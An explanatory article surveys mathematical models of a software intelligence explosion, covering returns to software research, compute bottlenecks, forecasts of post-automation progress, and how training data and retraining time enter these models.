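# Retraining time and self-generated data in models of a software intelligence explosion

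## What is a software intelligence explosion, and how do models represent it?

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI progress keeps speeding up because AI systems improve their own software, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. It is a narrower version of an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that each machine could then design a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide the process into three feedback loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. They expect the software loop to start first because it has the shortest delays, whereas new chip factories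 take years to build and a new stock of chips takes many months to produce.

Since 2025, several researchers have built small mathematical models of the software loop to study whether progress would keep accelerating or slow down after an initial burst. Developers would still have to train each new system, which takes time and data. In these models, how much either requirement could slow the loop depends partly on which inputs are included.

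### How developers make an AI system

The researchers mostly have large language models in mind, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights and have the network predict text, much of it from the internet, one word at a time. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct words more likely. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this stage, called pretraining or the main training run, takes about three months for a new leading model.

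The main training run produces a model that imitates text and does little else reliably. Developers make it useful through post-training, which covers further training and other improvements after the main run. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which further adjusts the weights based on people's judgements of the model's answers. Other improvements leave the weights unchanged. Developers can prompt the model to reason step by step, or add "scaffolding", extra software that gives it a web browser or chains several models into one agent. All of this takes much less time than the main run.

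In the last stage, a company can run many separate copies of the finished model, each using a tiny fraction of the computing power that went into training. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that the chips used to train a leading model of that time could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each writing about ten words a second. They expected the figure to reach many millions within a few years. A company that trains a system able to do research could therefore use the same chips to run a very large research staff immediately. However, they noted that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until the software became more efficient.

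In this literature, "software" means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, including the structure of the network, the training algorithm, the data, post-training, prompting and scaffolding. Some software improvements increase efficiency, so that a system does the same job with less computation. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis in which the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Other improvements increase capability, so that the new system does things the old one could not, or does them better. Efficiency gains can also lead to capability gains, because a company with a more efficient training method can use the saved computation to train a stronger model. Researchers therefore often speak of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently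 the software uses it.

An equation for this process needs a unit of software progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which Davidson and Houlden extend the earlier work, counts software as having doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. A gain in capability counts as a doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. This conversion takes guesswork, as they acknowledge. It also means that the models represent software as a single number, which rises with either a better data set or a better algorithm.

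### The loop, and a toy version of it

The loop starts at full automation of AI research, when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Eth and Davidson call such a system ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". In their calculations, Davidson and Houlden take full automation to mean 30 AI systems in place of each researcher, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times as much research labour. From then on, better software means more and better AI researchers, who find further improvements to the software.

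Both papers hold the number of chips constant to show what software can do alone. In reality, companies would probably keep buying chips, which would make progress faster.

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because improvements get harder to find once the easy ones have been made. Eth and Davidson illustrate these two opposing effects with a toy example in which identical AI workers do the research. Each worker writes one "paper" a month, and they measure progress by the number of papers. The papers don't make the workers any smarter. They only reduce the computing power each worker needs, so more workers can run on the same chips.

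Suppose there is one worker at the start, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the chips can run two workers. If the next doubling is three times as hard, it takes six papers, and the two workers need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, and four workers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles at each step but the number of papers needed triples, so each step lasts 50% longer than the one before. Eth and Davidson describe this as a fizzle.

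Now change one number. Each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, so the sequence begins with two papers, then three. The first doubling still takes two months. The second takes one and a half, because two workers share three papers, and the third a little over one month. Every doubling lasts 75% as long as its predecessor, and the durations form a shrinking series:

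2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

Taken literally, the model implies that efficiency becomes infinite eight months after full automation. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about seven and a half months, and all the later ones take place in the remaining two weeks. Eth and Davidson say that physical limits would stop the process at some point, but that it is unclear how much progress would come before then.

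The tipping point lies between these two cases. If the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time, from two to four to eight, the growth in the workforce cancels the growth in difficulty and every doubling takes two months. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, and the outcome depends on whether they get harder faster than the workforce grows.

### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson summarize this contest in a single quantity, the returns to software research, written r. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work ever done in the field, doubles. Outside the toy example, r covers capability as well as efficiency.

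If r = 0.7, one doubling of software requires 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies the total by 2^1.43, or about 2.69. Each doubling of software therefore needs about 2.69 times as much work as the one before. The research workforce has meanwhile doubled, so each doubling takes 2.69 ÷ 2, or about 1.35, times as long as the last. In general, this factor is 2^(1/r − 1), so successive doublings slow down if r is below 1 and speed up if r is above 1.

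Eth and Davidson illustrate the rule by assuming the first doubling takes one month, a figure they chose mainly for convenience. The table shows their two cases, with the boundary case between them.

| Returns (r) | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | about 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | about 73 days |

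In the top row, where r is 0.7, progress slows from the start, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. Eth and Davidson think this is roughly comparable to how much leading AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including gains from hardware growth. Even a fizzle can include a year of fast progress, because in the short run the starting speed matters as much as whether progress speeds up or slows down.

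An r of exactly 1 seems like it would be a coincidence, though Eth and Davidson mention one way r could stay close to 1. Governments and companies might put up barriers when progress looked too fast and remove them when it looked too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns as COVID cases rose and fell.

The parameter r describes how software responds to research effort, whoever does the research, so it can be estimated before full automation by comparing growth in the number of human researchers with growth in software quality over the same years. Eth and Davidson's best guess from such data was roughly 1 to 4, and Davidson and Houlden's later median was 1.2, both with wide uncertainty.

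### The growth equation

The toy example moves in jumps, and it leaves out experiments. Davidson and Houlden replace it with an equation from the economics of innovation. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the form goes back to the economist Jones, who in 1995 set out a theory in which ideas become harder to find and technology keeps growing only because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, grows too. Davidson and Houlden's version has three lines:

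Rate of increase of S = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

S is the level of software, R is research input, L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. The constants a, b, c and d set the initial speed.

The last line makes research labour, L, depend on software quality, S, which creates the feedback loop. When people do the research, L depends on hiring. After full automation, copies of the AI do the research, and on a fixed stock of chips L rises in proportion to S.

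The middle line combines labour with experiments, because researchers have to test their ideas for training methods, and tests use chips. The exponent α sets how much research depends on labour versus experiments, and Davidson and Houlden's median value for it is 0.5. Because C never grows in their scenario, doubling labour multiplies research input by only 2^0.5, or about 1.4.

In the first line, λ stands for crowding, which economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, and some steps have to wait for others. Combined with the factor of 0.5, a median λ of 0.6 means that doubling labour raises the pace of progress by about 23%, since 2^(0.6 × 0.5) is 1.23.

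The remaining symbol, β, measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: deleting duplicate text from web training data, and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of training data. At Davidson and Houlden's median β of 0.25, each doubling of software lowers the growth rate that a given research input can achieve by about 16%.

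Together, these assumptions imply that each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last, and that r equals λα ÷ β. At the median values, r is 0.3 ÷ 0.25, or 1.2, so progress accelerates, but each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the one before. Eth and Davidson's simpler rule, which ignores crowding, would make each doubling 11% shorter for the same r. The value of r alone determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it does so also depends on the product λα, which Davidson and Houlden call p.

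In the model so far, software can grow without limit. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling, the best software that could ever run on the chips, and reduce r by a fixed amount with each doubling of software so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. In a run that starts with r above 1, growth speeds up until r falls to 1, then slows. They acknowledge that returns might worsen much sooner, or hold up until software is close to the ceiling.

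Other researchers have kept the general form of the equation but disputed parts of it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a version with research labour but no separate term for experiments, in which progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β. A more serious dispute is over how to combine L and C. The middle line sets their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, to 1, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does not fix the elasticity. If it is below 1, the fixed stock of chips puts a maximum on research input, however many AI researchers there are.

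*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a different obstacle, research tasks that only humans can do. Efficiency gains multiply the AI's labour, while capability gains shrink the list of human-only tasks. In the long run the weaker effect determines the outcome, and an explosion requires the returns from each to exceed 1. In this model, running ever more copies of the same AI would not be enough to cause an explosion.

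### Where data and training time went

Davidson and Houlden's three lines have no term for training data or for the length of a training run. Data enters only as part of S, so the equation treats new training data like a new algorithm, as something researchers obtain by thinking and experimenting, at a difficulty set by β. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they do not model how AI might generate synthetic data (training material made by machines) and do not separate pretraining from post-training.

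Davidson and Houlden say they allowed for training time when they estimated the speed of progress just after full automation, and an appendix adds a correction for the need to retrain as progress speeds up. In the main equation, however, S and L rise together at every instant, so an improvement to the training method yields better AI researchers as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, a new method for the main training run helps only once a company has trained a new model with it.

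*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* focuses on this delay, which it calls "generation time", the time it takes to go once round the loop. (The paper's r is the exponent on software in the growth equation, so its values do not match those above.) It argues that real feedback moves in steps, and that if the steps cannot become shorter than some minimum, the toy example's runaway to infinity cannot occur, however large the gain from each step. Growth faster than exponential remains possible. If each round needed a new three-month main training run, a company could complete at most four rounds a year.

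## How fast and how far do the models say AI would improve?

Davidson and Houlden used their growth equation to simulate the period after full automation of AI research, with a fixed stock of chips. Their results, which Forethought published in August 2025, give a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% that they would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. Davidson and Houlden call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. Some of the inputs come from data and others are guesses, and the forecast depends on some of the guesses much more than on others.

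### How the simulation works

Davidson and Houlden's simulation takes as its baseline a recent software doubling time of three months. They started from an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shortened this to six months to allow for post-training, then halved it to three because a better training method also makes more capable models possible, which they value more than having more copies.

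The first doubling time is three months divided by the initial speed-up, or about 11 days if the speed-up is 8. After each doubling, the program multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p is the product λα from the growth equation. It also lowers r slightly. The scenario assumes that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check their safety or assess legal risks, and that each doubling of effective compute improves AI as much as it has in recent years.

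The user of the model has to choose four inputs. Davidson and Houlden gave each of them a range:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

They drew a random value for each input, ran the simulation, and repeated this to get a distribution of outcomes. The draws follow a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The median for p follows from their medians for α and λ, and they consider p the least important of the four.

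### The initial speed-up

Full automation, as Davidson and Houlden define it, multiplies research labour by 900. They chose this level because a much weaker definition would make the explosion start slowly, and a much stronger one would assume that much of it had already happened. With no extra chips for experiments, they expect a much smaller speed-up in software progress.

In an earlier survey, five AI researchers guessed that AI progress as a whole would run 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of 5. If software accounts for half of all progress, that means software progress 10 times as fast. When asked about separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the same researchers gave higher answers, equivalent to 28 times. AI researchers surveyed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, said they would work about 40% slower with a tenth of the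 computing power. *AI 2027* derives a speed-up of 21 from that answer.

The growth equation gives a 15-fold increase in the pace of progress. Having thirty times as many researchers raises the pace by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think thirty times faster raises it by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't add to the crowding among researchers.

Davidson and Houlden then chose a median of 8, lower than nearly all of these figures. They reasoned that weaker AI systems would have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. They used their judgement to decide how much to subtract for this.

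### How r went from 1.4 to 1.2

The best data on r came from Epoch AI's analysis of image-recognition systems, in which training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Epoch's preliminary work pointed to a somewhat higher value for language models, but Davidson and Houlden left that out as speculative. They then made five adjustments, which changed the estimate a great deal but largely offset one another, leaving it close to its starting value.

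| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 | Data on image recognition |
| More capable models | 2.8 | Mixed evidence, from which they chose a factor of 2 |
| Post-training | 4 | Judgement |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 | Judgement |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 | Two measured doubling times |
| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 | Depends on the guess about limits |

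The estimate doubles to 2.8 to account for the more capable models that an efficiency gain makes possible. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that each gain is equivalent to 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave more weight to the experiments and chose 2. The estimate then rises to 4 to allow for prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning, which the image-recognition data leave out.

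The next two adjustments follow from the fixed stock of chips. First, unlike past researchers, AI researchers on fixed hardware could not keep increasing the number of experiments they run each year. Second, some past gains may have been easy to find because growing hardware kept opening up discoveries that work only at large scale. OpenAI's image-recognition figures largely avoid this effect because they track a fixed standard of performance. They give a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch's nine, so Davidson and Houlden multiplied r by 9/16.

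The last adjustment lowers r because returns are expected to worsen by the time full automation arrives. No program running on a pocket calculator could match a top human expert, so software has a limit, at which research produces no more doublings and r is zero. If r falls evenly from 1.7 to zero over about ten orders of magnitude of progress, it drops by 0.17 for each one. Davidson and Houlden expected about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by 0.5.

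A small change in one of these judgements can move the result across the tipping point. Using 1.7 instead of 2 for the value of capability gains, with the other steps unchanged, would lower r to about 1.0. As a check, they estimated r from efficiency gains alone, without converting capability into copies, and got 1 to 2. Their final range, a factor of three on either side of 1.2, leaves about a 40% chance that progress slows down from the start.

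At the median values, even a run that accelerates at first soon stops accelerating. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1, which ends the acceleration, after a sixth of the distance to the limits, or just under two of the 11 orders of magnitude. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for nearly three quarters of the distance.

### The distance to the limits

Davidson and Houlden estimated this distance in two parts, using human learning as an intermediate point. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. They assumed that the first system capable of full automation would take 10^28 calculations to train, making its training four orders of magnitude less efficient than a human's. They widened this to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

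The second part is the gap between human learning and the best learning possible, and much of it comes from data. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years. Language model developers aim for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per weight. By that rule a brain gets far too little data for its size, and a model trained in the ideal proportions could match it with about 30,000 times less computation. The rule may not apply to brains, so Davidson and Houlden put the possible gain at between 10 and 100,000 times. They added smaller factors for, among other things, spending more time on relevant material, better teaching material and a better learning algorithm.

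The factors added up to between 4 and 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the upper end to 10 because they thought they might have counted some gains twice. Adding the first part gives the range of 6 to 16.

### What comes out

The results are measured in "years of progress", where one year is the amount AI improved in a typical recent year from chips and software together. Effective compute has grown roughly tenfold a year, so three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software. If chips are held fixed, software has to supply the whole gain, so three years of progress in one year requires as much software progress as six years produced at the old pace.

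OpenAI released GPT-2, which could write short passages, in 2019. The first version of ChatGPT came three years later, and o3, a model that reasons through problems step by step, came three years after that. To illustrate what six years of progress might do after full automation, Davidson and Houlden used estimates from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By these estimates, a company would go from 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, to 30 million far more capable ones, thinking 120 times as fast.

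The table gives the results before rounding. In the gradual version, AI's contribution builds up over five years instead of arriving all at once.

| Progress | Main simulation | Gradual version |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in 1 year | 56% | 59% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | 17% | 32% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | 12% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden's main conclusion is that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast. They rule out thirty times without a major change in how AI works, because a year of progress at today's pace takes about one order of magnitude of efficiency gains, so 30 years of progress would take 30. A variant that allows for the time needed to retrain each model gave almost the same figures.

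The headline figures mostly reflect Davidson and Houlden's guess about the initial speed-up. If software kept its initial pace for a whole year, without feedback, three years of progress in that year would need a speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would need at least 20. Random draws from their range exceed 6 about 60% of the time and 20 about 17% of the time, which is almost what the full simulation gives. The results are similar because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly balance over a year. Feedback has a clearer effect over four months. Three years of progress in that time would need a constant speed-up of at least 18, which comes up about 21% of the time, while the full simulation produces that much progress 41% of the time.

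The gradual version begins with today's AI, which adds 10% to the pace of software progress. The boost grows steadily to its full size as computing power rises 4,096-fold over five years and then stops growing. Because the simulation now includes the run-up to full automation, Davidson and Houlden removed the last adjustment to r, which returns the median to 1.7, and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away. These changes make the results more dramatic. Davidson later explained that with the original inputs, a gradual start would make the explosion slower.

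### Disputes over the limits

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader asked why Davidson and Houlden had guessed that a better learning algorithm would bring a gain of 3 to 30 times, rather than 300 or 3 million. The known limits of physics barely constrain the answer. Davidson, who had asked people with relevant expertise for their guesses, agreed that this part was especially ungrounded and that a wider range, with more weight on very dramatic outcomes, would be reasonable.

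Another reader added up the upper estimates and got 14 orders of magnitude above human learning, not 12. Davidson accepted the correction and reran the simulation with an upper end of 16 instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years rose from about 15% to about 25%. The chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%.

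Davidson defended a nearer limit by arguing that ten orders of magnitude already exceeds anything in the history of machine learning. The largest well-documented gain in training efficiency he knew of was about two orders of magnitude. The second reader replied that such measurements track how little computing power developers need to reproduce an old model, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on how good a model they can train with the same computing power. He also noted that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. These objections mainly affect the chance of extreme outcomes, because most runs slow down long before reaching the limits.

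Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much less progress. In 2025 they doubted a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, or about one year of progress in Davidson and Houlden's unit. The two pairs differ less on how long progress would accelerate than on total progress. At the median inputs, progress in Davidson and Houlden's simulation stops accelerating after about two orders of magnitude, but it starts so fast that several more follow while it slows down.

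### Can AI researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

The larger disagreement is over experiments. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, made new estimates of the returns to research effort. When they measured effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates were above 1 for image recognition, game-playing AI and language models, though very uncertain. They also measured effort by OpenAI's computing power and staff, which they estimated grew about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. They gave computing power a weight of two thirds, their guess at its share of research spending, which implies that effort grew about threefold a year. The training efficiency of language models also roughly tripled each year, so the estimated returns were just below 1.

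All of these estimates cover years when computing power and staff grew together. In a software intelligence explosion, only labour grows. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, the relevant returns are a third as large, and every central estimate falls below 1.

Davidson and Houlden faced the same problem, but they cut r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. They argued that the most useful experiments are about as large as a leading model's training run. Companies can't run more of these experiments than before, because leading models have grown along with computing power. They also thought that post-training research needs fewer chips. If they had instead cut r to a third of its value at that step and kept their other adjustments, the median r would be about 0.5, and progress in a typical simulation would slow down from the start. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much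 of past software progress came from the growing supply of chips for experiments.

Both calculations also assume that extra labour can always replace some computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tries to test this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the findings inconclusive.

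Ho and Whitfill thought that more statistics of this kind would add little because the data have flaws that are hard to repair. Counts of papers on language models miss ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition. Company data miss academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so the true returns could be higher than the estimates. They also objected that the growth equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Under the equation, enough AI researchers could make enormous progress in five minutes, even though some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

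Ho and Whitfill proposed several experiments. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much they discover. Researchers could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a fixed stock of chips would be less of an obstacle to an explosion. Other experiments could measure how much progress comes from better data and how much from better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill said they might think an explosion less likely if there were evidence that data plays a large role. Few organisations could run the most informative of these tests, because testing a method at the scale of a leading model takes as much computing power as training one.

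### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Davidson and Houlden simulated a world after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated the strength of the loop as it stood in 2026, with people still doing much of the research. They defined self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. In their model this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

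return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. They calculated the return to research by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both had roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. A tenfold increase in training compute has come with a rise of about 15 points on the index, or 6.5 points per unit of natural log. They assumed that a tenfold increase in software efficiency has the same effect. The loop is then self-sustaining if each extra point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

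They had almost no direct evidence on that last quantity, so they estimated it roughly from Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They add that labour is only one input to research, so the effect on total research effort would be smaller still.

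The 15% threshold is uncertain because published estimates of software progress vary widely. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the efficiency of all AI software grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make the return to research about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the generous 9%. An estimate of 2.5-fold a year for the pretraining of leading models raises the threshold to about 18%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham and colleagues couldn't tell how much of total spending went to this use.

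They also expect research effort to respond more strongly to AI progress as AI improves, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

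Other evidence suggests that a fixed supply of chips could stop the loop later, even if it becomes self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues cite work showing that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm helps only if the company has enough computing power to use it, so capability stops rising once new algorithms need more computing power than the company has. But the past pattern may have arisen because researchers expected more chips every year and had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply. AI researchers who didn't expect more chips might find such methods.

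Acceleration could also come in spurts. If training a model takes two processes and AI can improve only one of them, the other eventually accounts for nearly all of the cost, and further gains in the first make little difference. Some processes are also close to their limits. Software that uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of neural network.

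Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, described its calibration as "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They considered the effect of better AI on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop. They found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

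## Do the models assume that AI can produce its successors' data and training runs?

Most of the models assume that AI can produce its successors' data and training runs, although few include the assumption as an equation. A model in which research effort turns directly into better software assumes that a company can always find or make the data its next system needs. Training time has received more attention. Eth and Davidson discussed it as an obstacle, Davidson and Houlden adjusted their simulation for it, and Toby Ord made it the central variable of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

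### The 2023 takeoff model

The assumption goes back at least to Davidson's 2023 report on "takeoff speeds" for Open Philanthropy. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate a fifth of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of it. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in training, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. He then simulated how fast companies would achieve that increase through better software, cheaper chips and bigger budgets, with AI doing more and more of the research. The median result was about three years.

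Davidson assumed that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train such a system with 2020 methods, and that software progress only lowers that amount. The calculation leaves out data, although a training run thousands of times larger than its predecessors would also need something to learn from. Davidson acknowledged in his list of limitations that the framework covers software and computing power "but not data/environments". Environments are automatically scored tasks in which a model learns by trial and error.

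He also left out the time it takes to train and deploy an advanced system, and adjusted the results by eye to allow for it. His personal forecast kept the median at three years but gave a 10% chance that the transition would take more than 20 years, while the simulation gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 12.5 years. He also widened the forecast at the fast end to allow for sudden jumps in ability that the simulation could not produce.

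The report already contained a short version of the software loop. Davidson expected AI to go from matching professionals at all cognitive work to far surpassing them in less than a year. His main reason was that AI would multiply software research more than tenfold while software was already doubling about once a year. He did not include data or retraining in that reasoning.

### Data as a kind of software

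Eth and Davidson divided data between the two sources of AI progress. They grouped the amount of data with computing power, because developers usually increase both together, and techniques for obtaining high-quality data with software. When they held the stock of chips fixed, they ruled out the usual joint growth in chips and data. Research could still improve the data, and they noted that language models could already generate good training material for themselves. But they estimated the returns to research from years in which developers had more data and more chips each year.

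They treated training time as one of two major obstacles, along with the fixed supply of chips for experiments. If each generation of AI could build a successor only somewhat better than itself, and each successor needed months of training, progress could be far slower than the growth equation implies. They expected companies to shorten training runs or find improvements that need no retraining, and concluded that the obstacle would "likely delay [a software intelligence explosion] rather than prevent it". They did not change their equation to reflect any of this, and they called the question open.

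Davidson and Houlden treated all data as part of software and did not model how AI might generate synthetic data. As far as they could tell, this omission did not bias the results in either direction.

They also admitted that it is "arguably an aggressive assumption" that extra effective compute will go on improving AI as much as before, because companies may have to spend a lot of computing power on making high-quality data, which they did not have to do before. On a fixed stock of chips, that computing power would have to be taken from other uses, such as experiments or running the AI researchers. They said the assumption could also be too cautious, because new algorithms might make better use of extra compute than past ones did.

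Data enters the simulation in a second place, through the limits of software. Of the 4 to 14 orders of magnitude that Davidson and Houlden found between human learning and the best learning possible, about half or more came from data:

| Improvement to the data | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|
| More data than a person can take in | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of it relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
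| Higher quality | 3 to 300 times |

Companies can make some progress on the first two by collecting and sorting existing text, but the gain from quality requires more than that. Davidson and Houlden expected AI to assemble better data sets than any human teacher could, including demonstrations of work well above human level. Their limits therefore assume that AI can make a kind of data nobody has yet produced.

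Their estimate of r depends on this assumption. With limits ten orders of magnitude away, their last adjustment lowered r from 1.7 to 1.2. Removing the gain from data quality, which is about one and a half orders of magnitude in the middle of their range, lowers r further to 1.7 × (1 − 3 ÷ 8.5), or 1.1. Removing the highest figure in the range, 300 times, gives 1.02. Progress would still accelerate at first in both cases, but in the second r would be barely above the threshold of 1.

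In Davidson and Houlden's variant with retraining, the length of the training run halves each time the pace of software progress doubles. The company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, so progress accelerates more slowly. The results barely differ from the main ones, but the variant sets no minimum length for a training run, so they don't show what would happen if runs stopped getting shorter.

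The takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, uses a different method. Davidson and Houlden describe it as relying less on the returns to research and more on estimates of how long human researchers would take to develop superhuman AI without AI's help. Those estimates should include the time needed for data and training runs, since people would need both too. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimated that an AI matching the best human programmers would speed up software progress by a factor of 5, and one matching the best AI researchers by a factor of 417.

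Davidson and Houlden list smaller experiments, better priorities, better experiments and less wasted computing power as the sources of speed-up in that work. These are all gains in research. To speed up everything it does 417-fold, a company would also have to finish a three-month training run in about five hours. Davidson and Houlden place the *AI 2027* forecast towards the fast end of their own range, and by a rough calculation their model gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the forecast's median scenario.

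### Generation time

In the growth equation, software improves at every instant. Ord, who works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, replaced this with a sequence of systems, each of which builds the next. If A is a measure of capability and Aₙ is its value after n trips round the loop, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

where f(Aₙ) is the improvement that a system can add when it builds its successor. With trips of a fixed length, A cannot run away to infinity as it does in the toy example.

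Ord then let the generation time, the length of each trip, vary. He proved that A reaches infinity in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one.

If each trip takes half as long as the last, the times add up to a finite total (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), so infinitely many trips fit into two units of time. If the trips take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, although each trip is shorter than the one before. Ord uses two extreme cases to show that a runaway depends much more on how quickly the trips get shorter than on the size of the improvements. If trip times shrink as 1/n, there is no runaway even if every trip multiplies A by 2^A. If they shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a runaway even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to A.

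Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. The result is useful because it shows where a real explosion would change course. He thinks it highly unlikely that companies could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take decades, such as designing a new generation of chip-making machines, and others take months, such as improving pretraining. An AI can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds, but scaffolding is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

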